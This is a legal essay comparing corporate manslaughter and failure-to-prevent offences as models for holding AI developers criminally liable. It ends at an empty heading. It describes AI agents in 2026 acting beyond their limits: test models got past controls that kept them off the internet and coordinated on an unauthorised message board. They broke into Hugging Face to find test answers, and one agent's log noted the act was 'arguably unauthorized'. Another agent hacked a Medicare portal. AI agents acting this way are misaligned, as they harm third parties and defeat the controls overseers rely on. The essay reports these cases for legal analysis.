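# Corporate manslaughter and failure-to-prevent offences as models for AI developer liability

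## How English law convicts a company, and why AI harms are hard for it

Corporate manslaughter and the failure-to-prevent offences are crimes in British law that only an organisation can commit. The fault lies in how the organisation was run, so prosecutors need not prove that any one senior person had a guilty mind. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation commits corporate manslaughter when the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the dead person. A breach is gross when the conduct falls far below what anyone could reasonably expect of the organisation in the circumstances. The Bribery Act 2010 created the first failure-to-prevent offence, and one for fraud followed in 2023. A company commits one of these offences when someone acting for it commits a listed crime, unless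 the company proves that it had proper procedures to prevent such crimes.

Parliament passed the 2007 Act after a series of ferry, rail and fire disasters, and later created failure-to-prevent offences for bribery, tax evasion and fraud. Lawyers and at least one government are now asking whether either kind of offence would suit an AI developer, the company that trains a model and decides on its release or internal use, when its system kills people or does other grave harm. Both kinds exist to fill gaps in the ordinary criminal law, so this section starts with those gaps.

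### An act and a guilty mind

Most serious crimes require both a guilty act, such as killing someone or taking their property, and a guilty mind, such as intending to kill or being dishonest. A driver who hits a pedestrian through no fault of his own has done the act but had no guilty mind, so he has not committed a crime.

Gross negligence manslaughter does not require intention. A person commits it by breaching a duty of care to someone and so causing that person's death, where the breach is bad enough to count as a crime. The defendant in the leading case, *Adomako*, was an anaesthetist who failed to notice during an eye operation that a tube had come away from the ventilator.

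The law treats a company as a person that can own property and stand trial. But a company can act and think only through human beings, so a court must decide whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. For many offences only the acts matter. Regulation Tomorrow (2022), a legal blog, gives environmental and regulatory breaches as examples of strict liability, where the prosecution does not have to prove a guilty mind. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, counted over 5,000 convictions of corporations and similar bodies in 2020.

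Crimes that require a guilty mind are hard to apply to companies. American federal courts solved this by attributing to the company the knowledge and purposes of any agent acting within his authority. English judges thought this unjust. "We do not punish people in criminal courts for the misdeeds of others", Lord Morris said in 1971. Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, reads the English position as a moral argument in which the directors stand in for the company. On this reading, directors are moral agents, and a company's constitution gives them supreme authority over it. If the company's guilt is simply their guilt, it faces criminal blame only where a human being would.

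### The directing mind

The resulting rule is the identification doctrine, under which a company has a guilty mind only if someone who counts as its "directing mind and will" has one. The phrase comes from a 1915 case about a lost ship, and courts began to convict companies on this basis in 1944. Lord Denning later compared a company to a human body, with managers as its brain and ordinary employees as its hands.

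The leading case began in September 1969, when a Tesco shop in Northwich had a poster in its window offering giant packets of Radiant washing powder at 2s 11d, a shilling off. The cut-price packets had sold out, an assistant had refilled the shelf with ordinary ones, and a pensioner named Thomas Coane had to pay 3s 11d. The manager had not checked the shelf, although he had written "All special offers O.K." in the shop's record book that morning. Tesco was charged under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968, which gave a defence to a company that could show that the offence was the fault of "another person" and that the company had taken all reasonable precautions.

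In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that the store manager was legally a different person from Tesco, so Tesco won. The company owned many hundreds of shops, and a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director ranked between the manager and the board. Lord Reid said that the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers act as the company, but subordinates who carry out their orders do not, even if they have some discretion (quoted at length in Marson and Ferris, *Corporate Manslaughter*, 2019).

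An MP protested within weeks. According to Hansard (1971), the official record of Parliament, he told the minister that nobody had expected a large concern "to escape simply by blaming one of its managers". The minister proposed no action. Tesco had also satisfied the court that its training and supervision were sound, and similar proof now clears a company of failing to prevent fraud. But later courts applied the first half of the ruling to crimes much more serious than charging the wrong price.

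### The larger the company, the harder the conviction

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge because its crew had failed to close the loading doors. Prosecutors charged the operator, P&O European Ferries (Dover), with gross negligence manslaughter. Marson and Ferris recount that the case collapsed because there was too little evidence that anyone who counted as the company's controlling mind had been reckless enough.

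The prosecution also could not combine the failings of several people to make a company guilty, because the courts rejected this approach, known as aggregation. A missing instruction, an overstretched crew and a manager who ignored a memo might together sink a ship, even if each fault is modest and none is a director's. Lord Justice Rose defended the narrower rule in a later case, reasoning that courts would convict "entirely blameless" companies if every employee's state of mind belonged to the company. That is a fair worry about a rule with no limits, but it is less persuasive when a ferry company's ship sails with its doors open.

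In 1994, OLL Ltd, a small company, became the first to be convicted of this form of manslaughter. It had sent eight students on a canoe trip in Lyme Bay with unqualified instructors, and four of the students died. Some staff had already resigned and told the managing director, Peter Kite, that the firm lacked equipment and qualified instructors, but he did nothing. Kite was plainly the directing mind, so his guilt was also the company's. If the same warnings had gone to a regional safety manager in a firm with ten thousand employees, they would have done very little to prove the firm guilty.

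Parsons (2026) writes in *Senior managers beware* that manslaughter prosecutions under the doctrine succeeded only against small companies. Outside manslaughter, even the most senior executives of a large company might not count as its directing mind. In the Barclays decision of 2018, the court held that on the facts neither the bank's chief executive nor its chief finance officer was its directing mind (Taylor Wessing, 2023). The Law Commission had already said in 2010 that the doctrine could make it "impossibly difficult" to convict large companies with devolved management of some serious crimes (Fieldfisher, 2022).

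Parliament has since used the 2007 Act to abolish gross negligence manslaughter for companies and replace it with corporate manslaughter. For other crimes, it kept the doctrine but widened it so that a senior manager's crime can count as the company's own. This change applies to economic crimes from 2023 and more generally from 2026.

### What an AI developer decides, and what its system lacks

An AI developer looks much more like P&O than like OLL. Hardly anyone who works there will ever intend a death or a break-in, but their decisions may contribute to one. They choose what to train a model on, which behaviour to reward, which dangerous abilities to test for, and what result would stop the project. They choose safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its behaviour, or cutting it off from the internet. They also decide whether to release the model, to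 whom, and what to use it for inside the company, where the safeguards on the public version may not apply. Different teams may make these decisions months apart, and a disaster may happen only if several of them go wrong.

The harmful act then comes from elsewhere, possibly from a user with a guilty mind whom a court can convict. The user is neither a director nor an employee of the developer, so the law does not attribute his guilt to the company.

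Or it may come from the system itself. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, with little or no human direction. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that a human who did what some agents did this year would have committed a series of crimes. But an AI is not a legal person, so no court can try it. It is not a director or an employee either, so its conduct does not pass to the company as a director's would. The law also recognises no state of mind in it that could pass to the company. The law would have to find the crime in what the people behind the system did and knew, and they may have known nothing of the particular attack until it was over.

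### Two incidents in 2026

Slabe had in mind an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models got round the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find answers to the test. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot", with dangerous actions "that no human directed".

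Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on the company's technical report, that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act. By OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or grasp what it meant. Under the identification doctrine, this gives the company a nearly complete defence, because the people who knew were not the ones making the decisions. One agent's reasoning log contains the words "This is arguably unauthorized", and the intrusion went ahead. In a human hacker's diary, that line would be strong evidence of a guilty mind, but in an agent's log it is at most evidence of what the company's staff could have found out by reading the logs in time.

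Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Once it knew, its chief executive said he believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by the Jamaica Gleaner, reports that some legal experts think any criminal case would face an extremely high burden, because the agents acted autonomously and no evidence suggests that anyone designed them to break into other networks. It also reports that the director of the FBI told Congress the bureau should pursue people who create such models intending to commit a crime, which no one has suggested OpenAI did.

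The other incident happened earlier but came to light later. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the Australian government at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the email the next day. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

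Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). In November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. By then the government had accepted all of the inquiry's recommendations. One of them concerns a separate failure-to-prevent offence for AI companies, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report drawing on the BBC.

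### One case in three versions

Nobody died in either incident, and neither victim was in England. An invented case makes the proposals easier to compare. A developer with a turnover of £10 billion has built a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. Members of its safety staff warn in writing that the model could do serious damage and needs strong safeguards. The warnings reach managers, though it is not clear that any director reads them. The company proceeds with weakened safeguards.

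In version 1 the company releases the model, and a criminal uses it to disable a hospital network in England. Forty patients die.

In version 2, no criminal is involved. The company's own agent disables the hospital network unprompted during an internal test, and forty patients die.

In version 3 the hospital's engineers stop the attack, whether it comes from the criminal or from the agent, and nobody dies.

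The warnings and the decision to proceed are the same in every version. The versions differ in whether a guilty person stands between the developer and the harm, and in whether any harm occurs. The two real incidents are closest to version 3, except that in both the agents got in.

Some lawyers would apply to developers the test that the 2007 Act applies to a railway or a builder, which is whether the way it ran its activities caused the deaths and was a gross breach of a duty of care. Slabe and others prefer a failure-to-prevent offence, under which the developer is guilty if the harm occurs unless it proves that its precautions were reasonable. A third approach keeps the existing crimes but treats the act of a senior manager, or even of the AI system, as the company's own. The rest would rely on safety offences that punish exposing people to risk, or on civil claims in which the developer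 pays for the damage however careful it was.

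## The case for an offence modelled on corporate manslaughter

The UK Parliament's *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* applies to companies of every kind, including AI developers. If a developer's system killed people in Britain, prosecutors could consider a charge of corporate manslaughter without new legislation. Supporters of this model can therefore ask prosecutors to use the Act as it stands, or ask Parliament to write a separate AI offence on the same pattern, perhaps one that also covers harm short of death. Both options depend on the elements of the offence, most of which appear in sections 1 and 2 of the Act.

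### What the prosecution must prove

The offence applies to companies and other corporate bodies from any country, to police forces, to a list of government departments, and to partnerships, trade unions and employers' associations that employ people. It therefore covers a Delaware company, as long as the victim suffered the fatal harm in the United Kingdom or in one of a few connected places, such as a British ship.

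The death must result from the way the organisation managed or organised its activities. According to the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* (2007), this test "is not linked to a particular level of management", and the jury looks at how the organisation as a whole managed the activity. The Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), the report that led to the Act, gives the example of a lorry driver who kills someone by driving dangerously. Her employer is not guilty merely because she was at work. It may be guilty if she was exhausted because it demanded excessive hours, or because she kept volunteering for overtime and it had no system for noticing. Similarly, an engineer at an AI developer who mistypes a firewall rule has made an ordinary mistake, but letting engineers test hacking models with no independent check on the firewall is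 the developer's choice about how to organise the work.

This management failure need only be one cause of the death, but someone else's later act can sometimes break the causal link, which matters a great deal when that person is a hacker.

The organisation must also have owed the dead person a relevant duty of care. A duty of care is the obligation, in the law of negligence, to take reasonable care not to injure someone. The Act creates no new duties, so the duty must already exist in negligence and fall into one of the classes in section 2. Some classes cover duties to the organisation's own workers, people on its premises and people in custody. The classes that matter most for AI cover duties connected with supplying goods or services, any other commercial activity, and the use or keeping of "any plant, vehicle or other thing".

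These classes are wide. Supply counts "whether for consideration or not", so it includes giving a chatbot away free. Testing a model inside the company is very likely a commercial activity even if no customer ever uses the model. A court might hesitate over whether software is a "thing", but it would seldom need to decide. Under section 2(4), the negligence duty would still count if Parliament replaced negligence claims against developers with a statutory compensation scheme.

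The judge decides whether the duty existed and any facts needed to settle that question. The jury decides the rest, including whether the breach was gross. Section 8 lists matters for jurors to consider, starting with any failure to comply with health and safety legislation. The threshold for liability is deliberately high. The Law Commission wanted an offence of last resort, for cases where every other sanction seemed inadequate, and according to the official notes, a company is not liable if it had reasonable safeguards and someone died anyway.

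Finally, the way senior management handled the activities must be a substantial element in the breach. Senior management means the people who play significant roles in deciding how to manage or organise the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in actually managing or organising them. According to the notes, this includes people in strategic and regulatory compliance roles as well as those in the direct chain of command. At an AI developer, the definition would probably cover the head of safety as well as the head of research.

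### Exemptions, consent and individuals

Sections 3 to 7 exclude some duties from the offence. The exemptions cover public authorities' policy decisions (such as how to divide a budget), military operations, much police work, emergency responses by fire, rescue and NHS bodies, and child protection and probation work. Most of them apply to public bodies and not to their suppliers. If the armed forces used a commercial AI model in combat, section 4 would exempt the Ministry of Defence's duties but not the developer's. The exemption for exclusively public functions is not limited to public bodies, so a private company might benefit from it when doing work that only a statute or the Crown's own powers can authorise.

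A prosecution for corporate manslaughter in England and Wales needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Crown Prosecution Service. The Law Commission had rejected this safeguard. It accepted that such a broadly worded offence might attract unsuitable private prosecutions, but thought it "perverse" to remove the right to bring one in the cases where people were most likely to use it. Parliament removed the right anyway. If forty patients died and the Director declined to charge the developer, their families could not bring this charge themselves. They could ask a court to review the decision, but the Commission noted that such applications succeed only in limited circumstances.

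No individual can be guilty of aiding, abetting, counselling or procuring corporate manslaughter, or of encouraging or assisting it. A developer's chief executive therefore cannot go to prison for this offence, whatever part they played. The Commission proposed this exclusion because its corporate offence, unlike the one it proposed for individuals, did not require the risk of death to be obvious, and it did not want employees convicted on that lower standard. Insurance Age's *Corporate manslaughter clarified* reported that MPs later pressed for a way to reach the individuals responsible and that the government refused.

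Directors and other individuals can still be charged under health and safety law or the general criminal law, according to *About corporate manslaughter*, a summary by the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. A company's conviction might also lead to claims against them. Petrin (2026) notes in *Corporate Accountability for AI* that when a company becomes liable for harm that AI causes to outsiders, its directors and officers may face claims that they breached their duties to it.

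### From "management failure" to senior management

The original plan did not include the senior management element. In March 1996, the Law Commission reported that it could find only four manslaughter prosecutions of companies in English history, with one conviction, that of the company behind the Lyme Bay canoe trip. Public inquiries had criticised London Underground after the King's Cross fire (31 deaths), the operator of the Piper Alpha oil platform (167 deaths) and British Rail after the Clapham crash (35 deaths), but none of the three had been convicted of manslaughter.

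The Commission considered several ways of making companies answerable. It rejected vicarious liability, the American rule that makes a company guilty of its employees' crimes, because it would punish even a company that had taken great care to prevent the accident. It rejected adding together the faults of several controlling officers, because prosecutors would still have to investigate what each of them had done and known. It also set aside a proposal by the legal scholars Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite to judge a company by whether it corrected its practices and compensated the victims after the accident. That approach might suit AI developers well, since some dangerous behaviour appears only once a system is running, but the Commission thought it too large a change to make for one crime.

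The Commission proposed instead an offence of "corporate killing", which turned on a "management failure". This meant that the way a corporation managed or organised its activities failed to ensure the health and safety of people who worked in them or were affected by them. The Commission took the concept from an employer's civil duty to provide a safe system of work, and used old cases to show what would count as a management failure. In one, a heavy voltage regulator that nobody had tied down fell off a lorry and carried a workman with it. The House of Lords held that the employer was not at fault, because loading a lorry was a routine matter for the man in charge on the spot. In another, a window sash came down on a cleaner's hand and he fell. His employer was at fault because it had left its cleaners to devise their own precautions against an obvious danger, without instructions or even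 a wedge to hold the window open.

The line therefore depends on the kind of failure, whereas the identification doctrine depends on the rank of the person who failed. The Commission applied its proposal to the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the bow doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer thought he only had to check that the assistant bosun was at the controls. Staying until the doors closed would have taken him less than three minutes, but loading officers felt pressure to leave the berth at once. The company's standing orders did not mention closing the doors. Its ships had sailed with open doors before, and managers had not acted on the reports. The Commission thought a jury could probably find, without needing to find any director guilty, that the company's failure to devise a safe system was another cause of the 188 deaths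 and that its conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably have expected.

Ministers endorsed the idea. Jack Straw, as Home Secretary, conceded that organisations had too often "been able to escape liability for errors" that would have convicted an individual, according to Brightmine's *Penalising corporate killers*. But the draft Bill of March 2005 changed the test so that, in Personnel Today's summary, a company would be guilty only if the way its senior managers ran its activities caused the death. Thomas (2005) reported MPs' objection that this gave top managers a "perverse incentive" to delegate safety decisions to more junior staff.

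That incentive would have revived the old problem in a milder form. Under the draft Bill, a company would have been less exposed to liability the further its safety decisions sat from its senior managers, who are a larger group than the directing minds but are still defined by rank. Prosecutors would again have had to work out who in the hierarchy did what, which would have been harder in a large company with more layers of management.

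The government partly gave way. The Home Office's *The Government Reply to the First Joint Report* (2006) accepted the need for a test that "better captures the essence of corporate culpability". Insurance Times understood that the new test would examine how the company as a whole was run. The Act is a compromise under which the breach can arise anywhere in the way the organisation runs its activities, but senior management must account for a substantial element of it. A chief executive who hands safety to junior staff and never checks on them gains much less from doing so, because delegating is itself a way of organising the company's activities.

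Lawyers disagree about how much harm the remaining condition does. Peters & Peters' *Hauling companies into the dock* (2022), a law firm's commentary, concedes that the words "significant" and "substantial" are uncertain, but says they had not yet caused problems in corporate manslaughter prosecutions. Roper (2022) argues that there have been so few cases mainly because of a complex enforcement environment, not the need to prove senior management's involvement. Neither point shows what would happen in a trial of a company with many thousands of staff, because prosecutors may drop difficult cases before a court has to interpret the words.

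The government's decision to keep the duty of care may matter more for AI. The MPs had asked it to drop this requirement, as the Law Commission had proposed, so that a company would be liable whenever a management failure killed an employee or anyone else its activities affected. The Home Office refused because manslaughter by gross negligence already required a duty of care. Prosecutors must therefore persuade a judge that an AI developer owed a duty to a stranger who may never have heard of it before a jury can decide whether the developer failed to keep people safe.

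Victoria and other parts of Australia have a variant of this offence, industrial manslaughter, which makes it a crime for an employer to cause a death at work through negligence. Slabe, who led the introduction of such offences as a policy adviser there, says they exposed employers to fines in the tens of millions and their officers to as much as 25 years in prison. The threat to officers is the main difference from the British Act, and some people would want the heads of AI companies to face the same threat. But an offence about deaths at work suits a scaffold collapse better than a patient's death in a hospital hundreds of miles from the developer's offices. A legislator who borrowed it for AI would want the personal liability without the link to the workplace.

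### The argument for using it on AI developers

Slabe has first-hand knowledge of the manslaughter model, but he chose the failure-to-prevent pattern for AI. Other writers have come closer to the manslaughter model. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues by analogy with workplace safety cases that a corporation may be criminally liable when its AI causes a death, if the corporation was negligent or had criminal intent. *Forms of Robot Liability* observes that punishing an individual for a robot's harm works only if someone can identify a person who was reckless or negligent in producing, coding or training it. Because CIPPIC was writing about Canada and *Forms of Robot Liability* is about robots, the case for applying the British offence to AI developers has to draw mostly on the reasons that reformers gave for the offence.

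The offence allows a jury to add up failings across many people. The Health and Safety Executive told the Law Commission that deaths were rarely caused by one person's negligence alone, and usually resulted from a failure in the systems for controlling risk, to which someone's carelessness then contributed. The same could happen in AI development. One team may reward a model for persistence, another may run out of time to test what it does when blocked, a third may leave a gap in the network controls, and a manager may refuse to move the launch date. Each person's fault may be minor. Before 2007, prosecutors could not combine such faults against the company, but now they can present the whole arrangement to a jury as the company's own conduct.

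The Hugging Face attack shows how this would work, although nobody died in it. The leaders' ignorance of the agents' message board helps OpenAI under the identification doctrine, but under the 2007 Act it would raise the question of why the company's reporting arrangements did not bring what an internal team had seen to people who could act on it. The answer might be innocent, or the failure might fall short of gross, but a jury would at least hear the evidence.

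The offence also requires no guilty mind. The Law Commission decided that the prosecution should not even have to show that the risk was obvious, because a company is not a human being and no one can imagine what a reasonable person in its position would have noticed. The Act has no such requirement, so a court would not have to decide what an AI agent "knew". The offence also does not require an underlying crime, which the existing failure-to-prevent offences require and an AI system cannot commit. Slabe avoids this problem by designing a new offence that starts from harm, and counts it as an advantage that prosecutors would never have to fit an AI's conduct to the elements of a crime. Corporate manslaughter has had that advantage since it came into force in April 2008, at least where people have died.

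The name of the offence also matters, because a manslaughter conviction makes the death central to the case. Some of the people the Commission consulted complained that health and safety offences treat a death as legally irrelevant, and that courts therefore imposed small fines after fatal accidents. The government defended limiting corporate manslaughter to deaths by pointing to "the unique gravity of the consequences". A conviction also carries weight because it is hard to get. The prosecution must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, while a company on trial for failing to prevent fraud can be convicted because it could not prove that its procedures were good enough. Requiring the prosecution to prove its case is better if the aim is to say publicly that a developer did something terrible.

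That strength also makes prosecution harder. Nearly all the evidence about an AI developer's decisions is inside the company, in test results, internal messages and the memories of staff. Slabe would therefore put the burden of proof on the company, so that "the onus sits where the evidence sits". Under the manslaughter model, prosecutors would have to obtain that evidence and explain it to jurors who have never trained a model.

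The senior management requirement has caused the most argument, but it may be the part of the model that fits AI best. At a railway, the decisive mistake may lie with a maintenance team far below senior management. Releasing a leading AI model, by contrast, is a large decision about the company's main product. The people who approve it are very likely to count as senior management, because they are deciding how to run a substantial part of the business. If they approve a release with weakened safeguards, prosecutors do not have to trace the fault up from junior staff.

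When the Law Commission consulted on its proposal, opponents objected that the threat of prosecution would make witnesses reluctant to help a public inquiry after a disaster. This had happened after the pleasure boat *Marchioness* sank in the Thames with the loss of 51 lives, when some witnesses refused to give statements. The Commission replied that any possible prosecution has this effect, and that witnesses could not incriminate themselves as accessories to the corporate offence because individuals cannot be accessories to it. This answers the worry about individual witnesses better than the worry about companies. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from a report that OpenAI chose to publish, and a company that expected a manslaughter trial might publish less. However, once people had died, the police would investigate even if the company published nothing.

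### The three versions under the Act

In version 1 of the invented case, a criminal uses the released model and forty patients die. Releasing it with weakened safeguards, against written advice, is clearly part of how the developer runs its activities, and the written warnings would be central to proving a gross breach. Perhaps no director read them, which could end the case under the identification doctrine but would matter much less under the Act. Prosecutors could point to the managers who did read them, if they were senior enough, and to whoever approved the release without asking what the safety staff thought.

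The duty of care and causation are the weak points. A judge would have to hold that the developer owed patients who never used its product a duty to protect them from a danger that came partly from a criminal. The jury would then have to find that the developer's failure was a cause of the deaths despite what the criminal did.

Version 2 nearly reverses these difficulties. The developer's own agent disables the network during an internal test, so no criminal comes between the company and the patients. No customer received anything, which rules out the supply of goods or services, but the test was very likely part of a commercial activity, and the developer was using the model at the time. Senior management is now the harder element to prove. A company may leave the design of an internal test to a team several levels below the people who approve releases, and a mistake by that team alone would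 be like the untied regulator on the lorry. Prosecutors would have to show that senior people set up or tolerated arrangements in which a dangerous model could run with weak safeguards. The written warnings would help, since managers had them before the test and the company still went ahead.

In version 3 nobody dies, so the Act does not apply, even though the developer's decision was the same. It would not cover the Hugging Face or Medicare incidents either.

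MPs noticed part of this gap in 2005, when they agreed to leave serious injury out of the Bill to keep it simple and avoid delay. But they urged the government to consider using the Act as a template for other crimes, such as corporate grievous bodily harm. The Home Office replied that health and safety law already dealt with injuries, and that an overlap might confuse police and regulators about which offence to pursue. It accepted, however, that the new approach "might be utilised for future criminal offences if appropriate".

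An AI offence could take up that suggestion by listing other grave harms alongside death. A week-long network outage that forced a hospital to cancel operations might then be enough, even if every patient survived. Version 3 would still fall outside the offence, because the engineers stopped the attack before it did any harm. To cover it, Parliament would have to punish the developer for exposing people to the risk, as health and safety law does.

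## The case for a failure-to-prevent offence

A failure-to-prevent offence does not require prosecutors to prove a death, a duty of care, a gross breach or the role of senior management, as corporate manslaughter does. Parliament has created four of these offences in three Acts. None of them would cover the AI developer in the invented case, so supporters of this model want a new offence with the same structure.

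### Bribery, tax evasion and fraud

Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010 makes a company guilty if a person associated with it bribes someone to win or keep business, or a business advantage, for the company. An associated person is anyone who performs services for or on behalf of the company, such as an employee, an agent or a subsidiary. Suppose a manufacturer's sales agent abroad pays an official to secure a contract. Prosecutors must prove that the agent committed bribery, but they need not prosecute him first or show that anyone at head office knew. The manufacturer can then escape conviction only by proving that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent such bribery.

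Sections 45 and 46 of the *Criminal Finances Act 2017* cover companies whose staff help other people evade tax, in Britain or abroad. Prosecutors must prove two people's crimes. If a bank adviser helps a client hide income, for example, they must prove that the client evaded tax and that the adviser knowingly helped. The bank can be guilty even if the adviser did not mean to benefit it. But he must have been acting as the bank's employee at the time, so helping his brother with a false tax return at the weekend would not count.

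The fraud offence, in section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, applies when an associated person commits a listed crime, such as fraud by false representation, intending to benefit the company or a client he is serving on its behalf. An accountant who falsifies a client's records to help the client could make his firm guilty, unless the firm was an intended victim. Unlike the others, this offence applies only to large organisations, although ministers can change or remove the size threshold without a new Act.

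The bribery offence came into force in July 2011 (ICAEW, *The Bribery Act 2010*), the tax offences on 30 September 2017 (Kingsley Napley), and the fraud offence on 1 September 2025 (Dechert, *The UK's New Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence*, 2025).

| | Bribery (2010 Act) | Helping tax evasion (2017 Act) | Fraud (2023 Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying crime | Bribing another person, including a foreign public official | Knowingly helping someone evade UK or foreign tax, where that person did evade it | A listed fraud offence, or helping someone commit one |
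| Associated person | Anyone who performs services for or on behalf of the company | An employee, agent or other service provider, acting in that capacity | An employee, agent, subsidiary or other service provider, or a subsidiary's employee |
| Intended benefit | Business or a business advantage for the company | None needed | Any benefit to the company or to a client whom the associated person serves on its behalf |
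| Size threshold | None | None | Two of: turnover above £36 million, balance sheet above £18 million, more than 250 employees |
| Wording of the defence | "Adequate procedures" | Procedures that were reasonable in all the circumstances, or circumstances in which it was reasonable to have none | The same as for tax |
| Who must prove the defence | The company | The company | The company |

On a literal reading of the bribery defence, the fact that someone paid a bribe shows that the company's procedures were not adequate. The later Acts avoid this problem by referring to what it was reasonable to expect of the company. They also judge the procedures as they stood when the crime took place. Under a similar timing rule, careful testing before release would not protect an AI developer that later learned of a danger and left the model on sale. The Law Commission thought that judging companies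 by how they responded after an accident would be too large a change, but a timing rule would have some of the same effect.

Each Act requires the government to publish guidance on prevention procedures. The Fraud Advisory Panel's *Criminal Finances Act 2017* (2020) notes that the six principles in the tax guidance mirror those for bribery, and Ashfords' *Failure to prevent fraud becomes legal offence in UK* (2025) counts six for fraud as well. With small differences in wording and order, they are:

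- proportionate procedures, which suit the company's size and the risks it faces
- top-level commitment, meaning that directors visibly support prevention
- risk assessment, which the company repeats and records
- due diligence on the people who will act for the company
- communication, including training
- monitoring and review, so that the company finds out whether its procedures work and changes them if they do not

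The Home Office's *Guidance to organisations on the offence of failure to prevent fraud* says it is advisory, so a jury still has to decide whether a particular company did enough. Some of its principles have obvious counterparts in AI development, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, but what would count as reasonable for an AI developer is unsettled.

### Why the invented case falls outside all three Acts

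The developer's engineers and managers are associated persons, but none of them has bribed anyone, helped a tax evader or committed fraud. The criminal in version 1 is not an associated person, because he performs no services for the developer and, if anything, receives services from it.

The AI agent in version 2 looks more promising, but it cannot be an associated person because it is software, and a person in law is a human being or a body such as a company. The agent does work for the developer in the everyday sense, and the Acts list an "agent" among the people who can be associated with a company, but there the word means a person who acts on someone else's behalf.

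Parliament could change that definition, but prosecutors would still have to prove the underlying crimes, which all require a human mind. A briber must intend the payment to influence someone or reward misconduct, or know that accepting it would be improper. A person who helps a tax evader must do so knowingly, and most of the listed frauds require dishonesty. Prosecutors would have to show that a language model was dishonest, and the law has no test for that.

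A further difficulty is that the bribery and fraud offences require the associated person to intend to benefit the company or, for fraud, a client. Nobody disabled the hospital network to benefit the developer. The tax offences have no such requirement, so Parliament has a precedent if it wants to leave intended benefit out of an AI offence.

A developer might still be guilty of failing to prevent fraud if a sales manager lied to a hospital about a model's safety tests to win a contract. The conviction would be for failing to prevent that fraud, though, and would not cover the forty deaths.

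Ministers may add only three kinds of offence to the fraud list: offences of dishonesty, offences similar to those already on it, and certain money-laundering offences. Hacking and manslaughter are none of these, so closing the gap with an AI offence would need a new Act.

In 2022, the Law Commission's options paper on corporate criminal liability set out possible offences of failing to prevent fraud, human rights abuses, ill-treatment or neglect, and computer misuse. These were options for the government rather than recommendations, and Parliament took up only the fraud offence. Computer misuse, the legal name for hacking and related crimes, is the closest to the AI incidents of 2026. An offence of failing to prevent it would suit the case of an employee who breaks into a rival's network to help his employer. But it would depend on a human hacker who worked for the company, so it would not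 cover version 1, where the hacker is a stranger, or version 2, where there is no human hacker.

### Slabe's proposal

Slabe adapts the fraud offence by replacing the associated person's crime with the conduct of an AI system. Prosecutors would have to prove that the system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system, but not that the system knew or intended anything. Deployment would include internal use, so a developer could not escape liability by arguing that the model was still in testing.

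The company would then avoid conviction if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to stop the system from causing such harm or "materially assisting or encouraging" it. The quoted phrase shows that Slabe wants the offence to cover criminals' misuse of a model as well as agents that go wrong by themselves. He writes that the developer would answer "for its own failure to prevent" the harm, not for the AI's actions.

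He considered leaving out the defence. He is sympathetic to strict liability in civil claims, where the developer would pay for the damage however careful it had been, but he thinks that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a criminal conviction is meant to express. It might also deter useful work. Transporting nuclear waste serves one narrow purpose, so society loses little if the law discourages some of it, whereas AI has no such limit on its uses.

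Slabe wrote mainly for American readers and offers American precedents. In *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior company officers for their employees' violations. An officer could be guilty without taking part in the violation or knowing about it, but could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent it. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank wilfully to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. The banking crime is a good precedent for punishing poor precautions, but a weak one for making the company prove its innocence, because prosecutors have to prove wilfulness.

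His proposal is an outline in an opinion article and leaves much for a drafter to settle. He gives no figure for the harm threshold. In one place he requires the system to have caused the harm, and in another only to have materially contributed to it, which would make a large difference when a criminal is involved. The words "developed and deployed" would also cause arguments about models that anyone can download. If a hospital supplier modifies such a model and runs it, a court would have to decide whether the modified version is still the original developer's system.

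### The Australian recommendation

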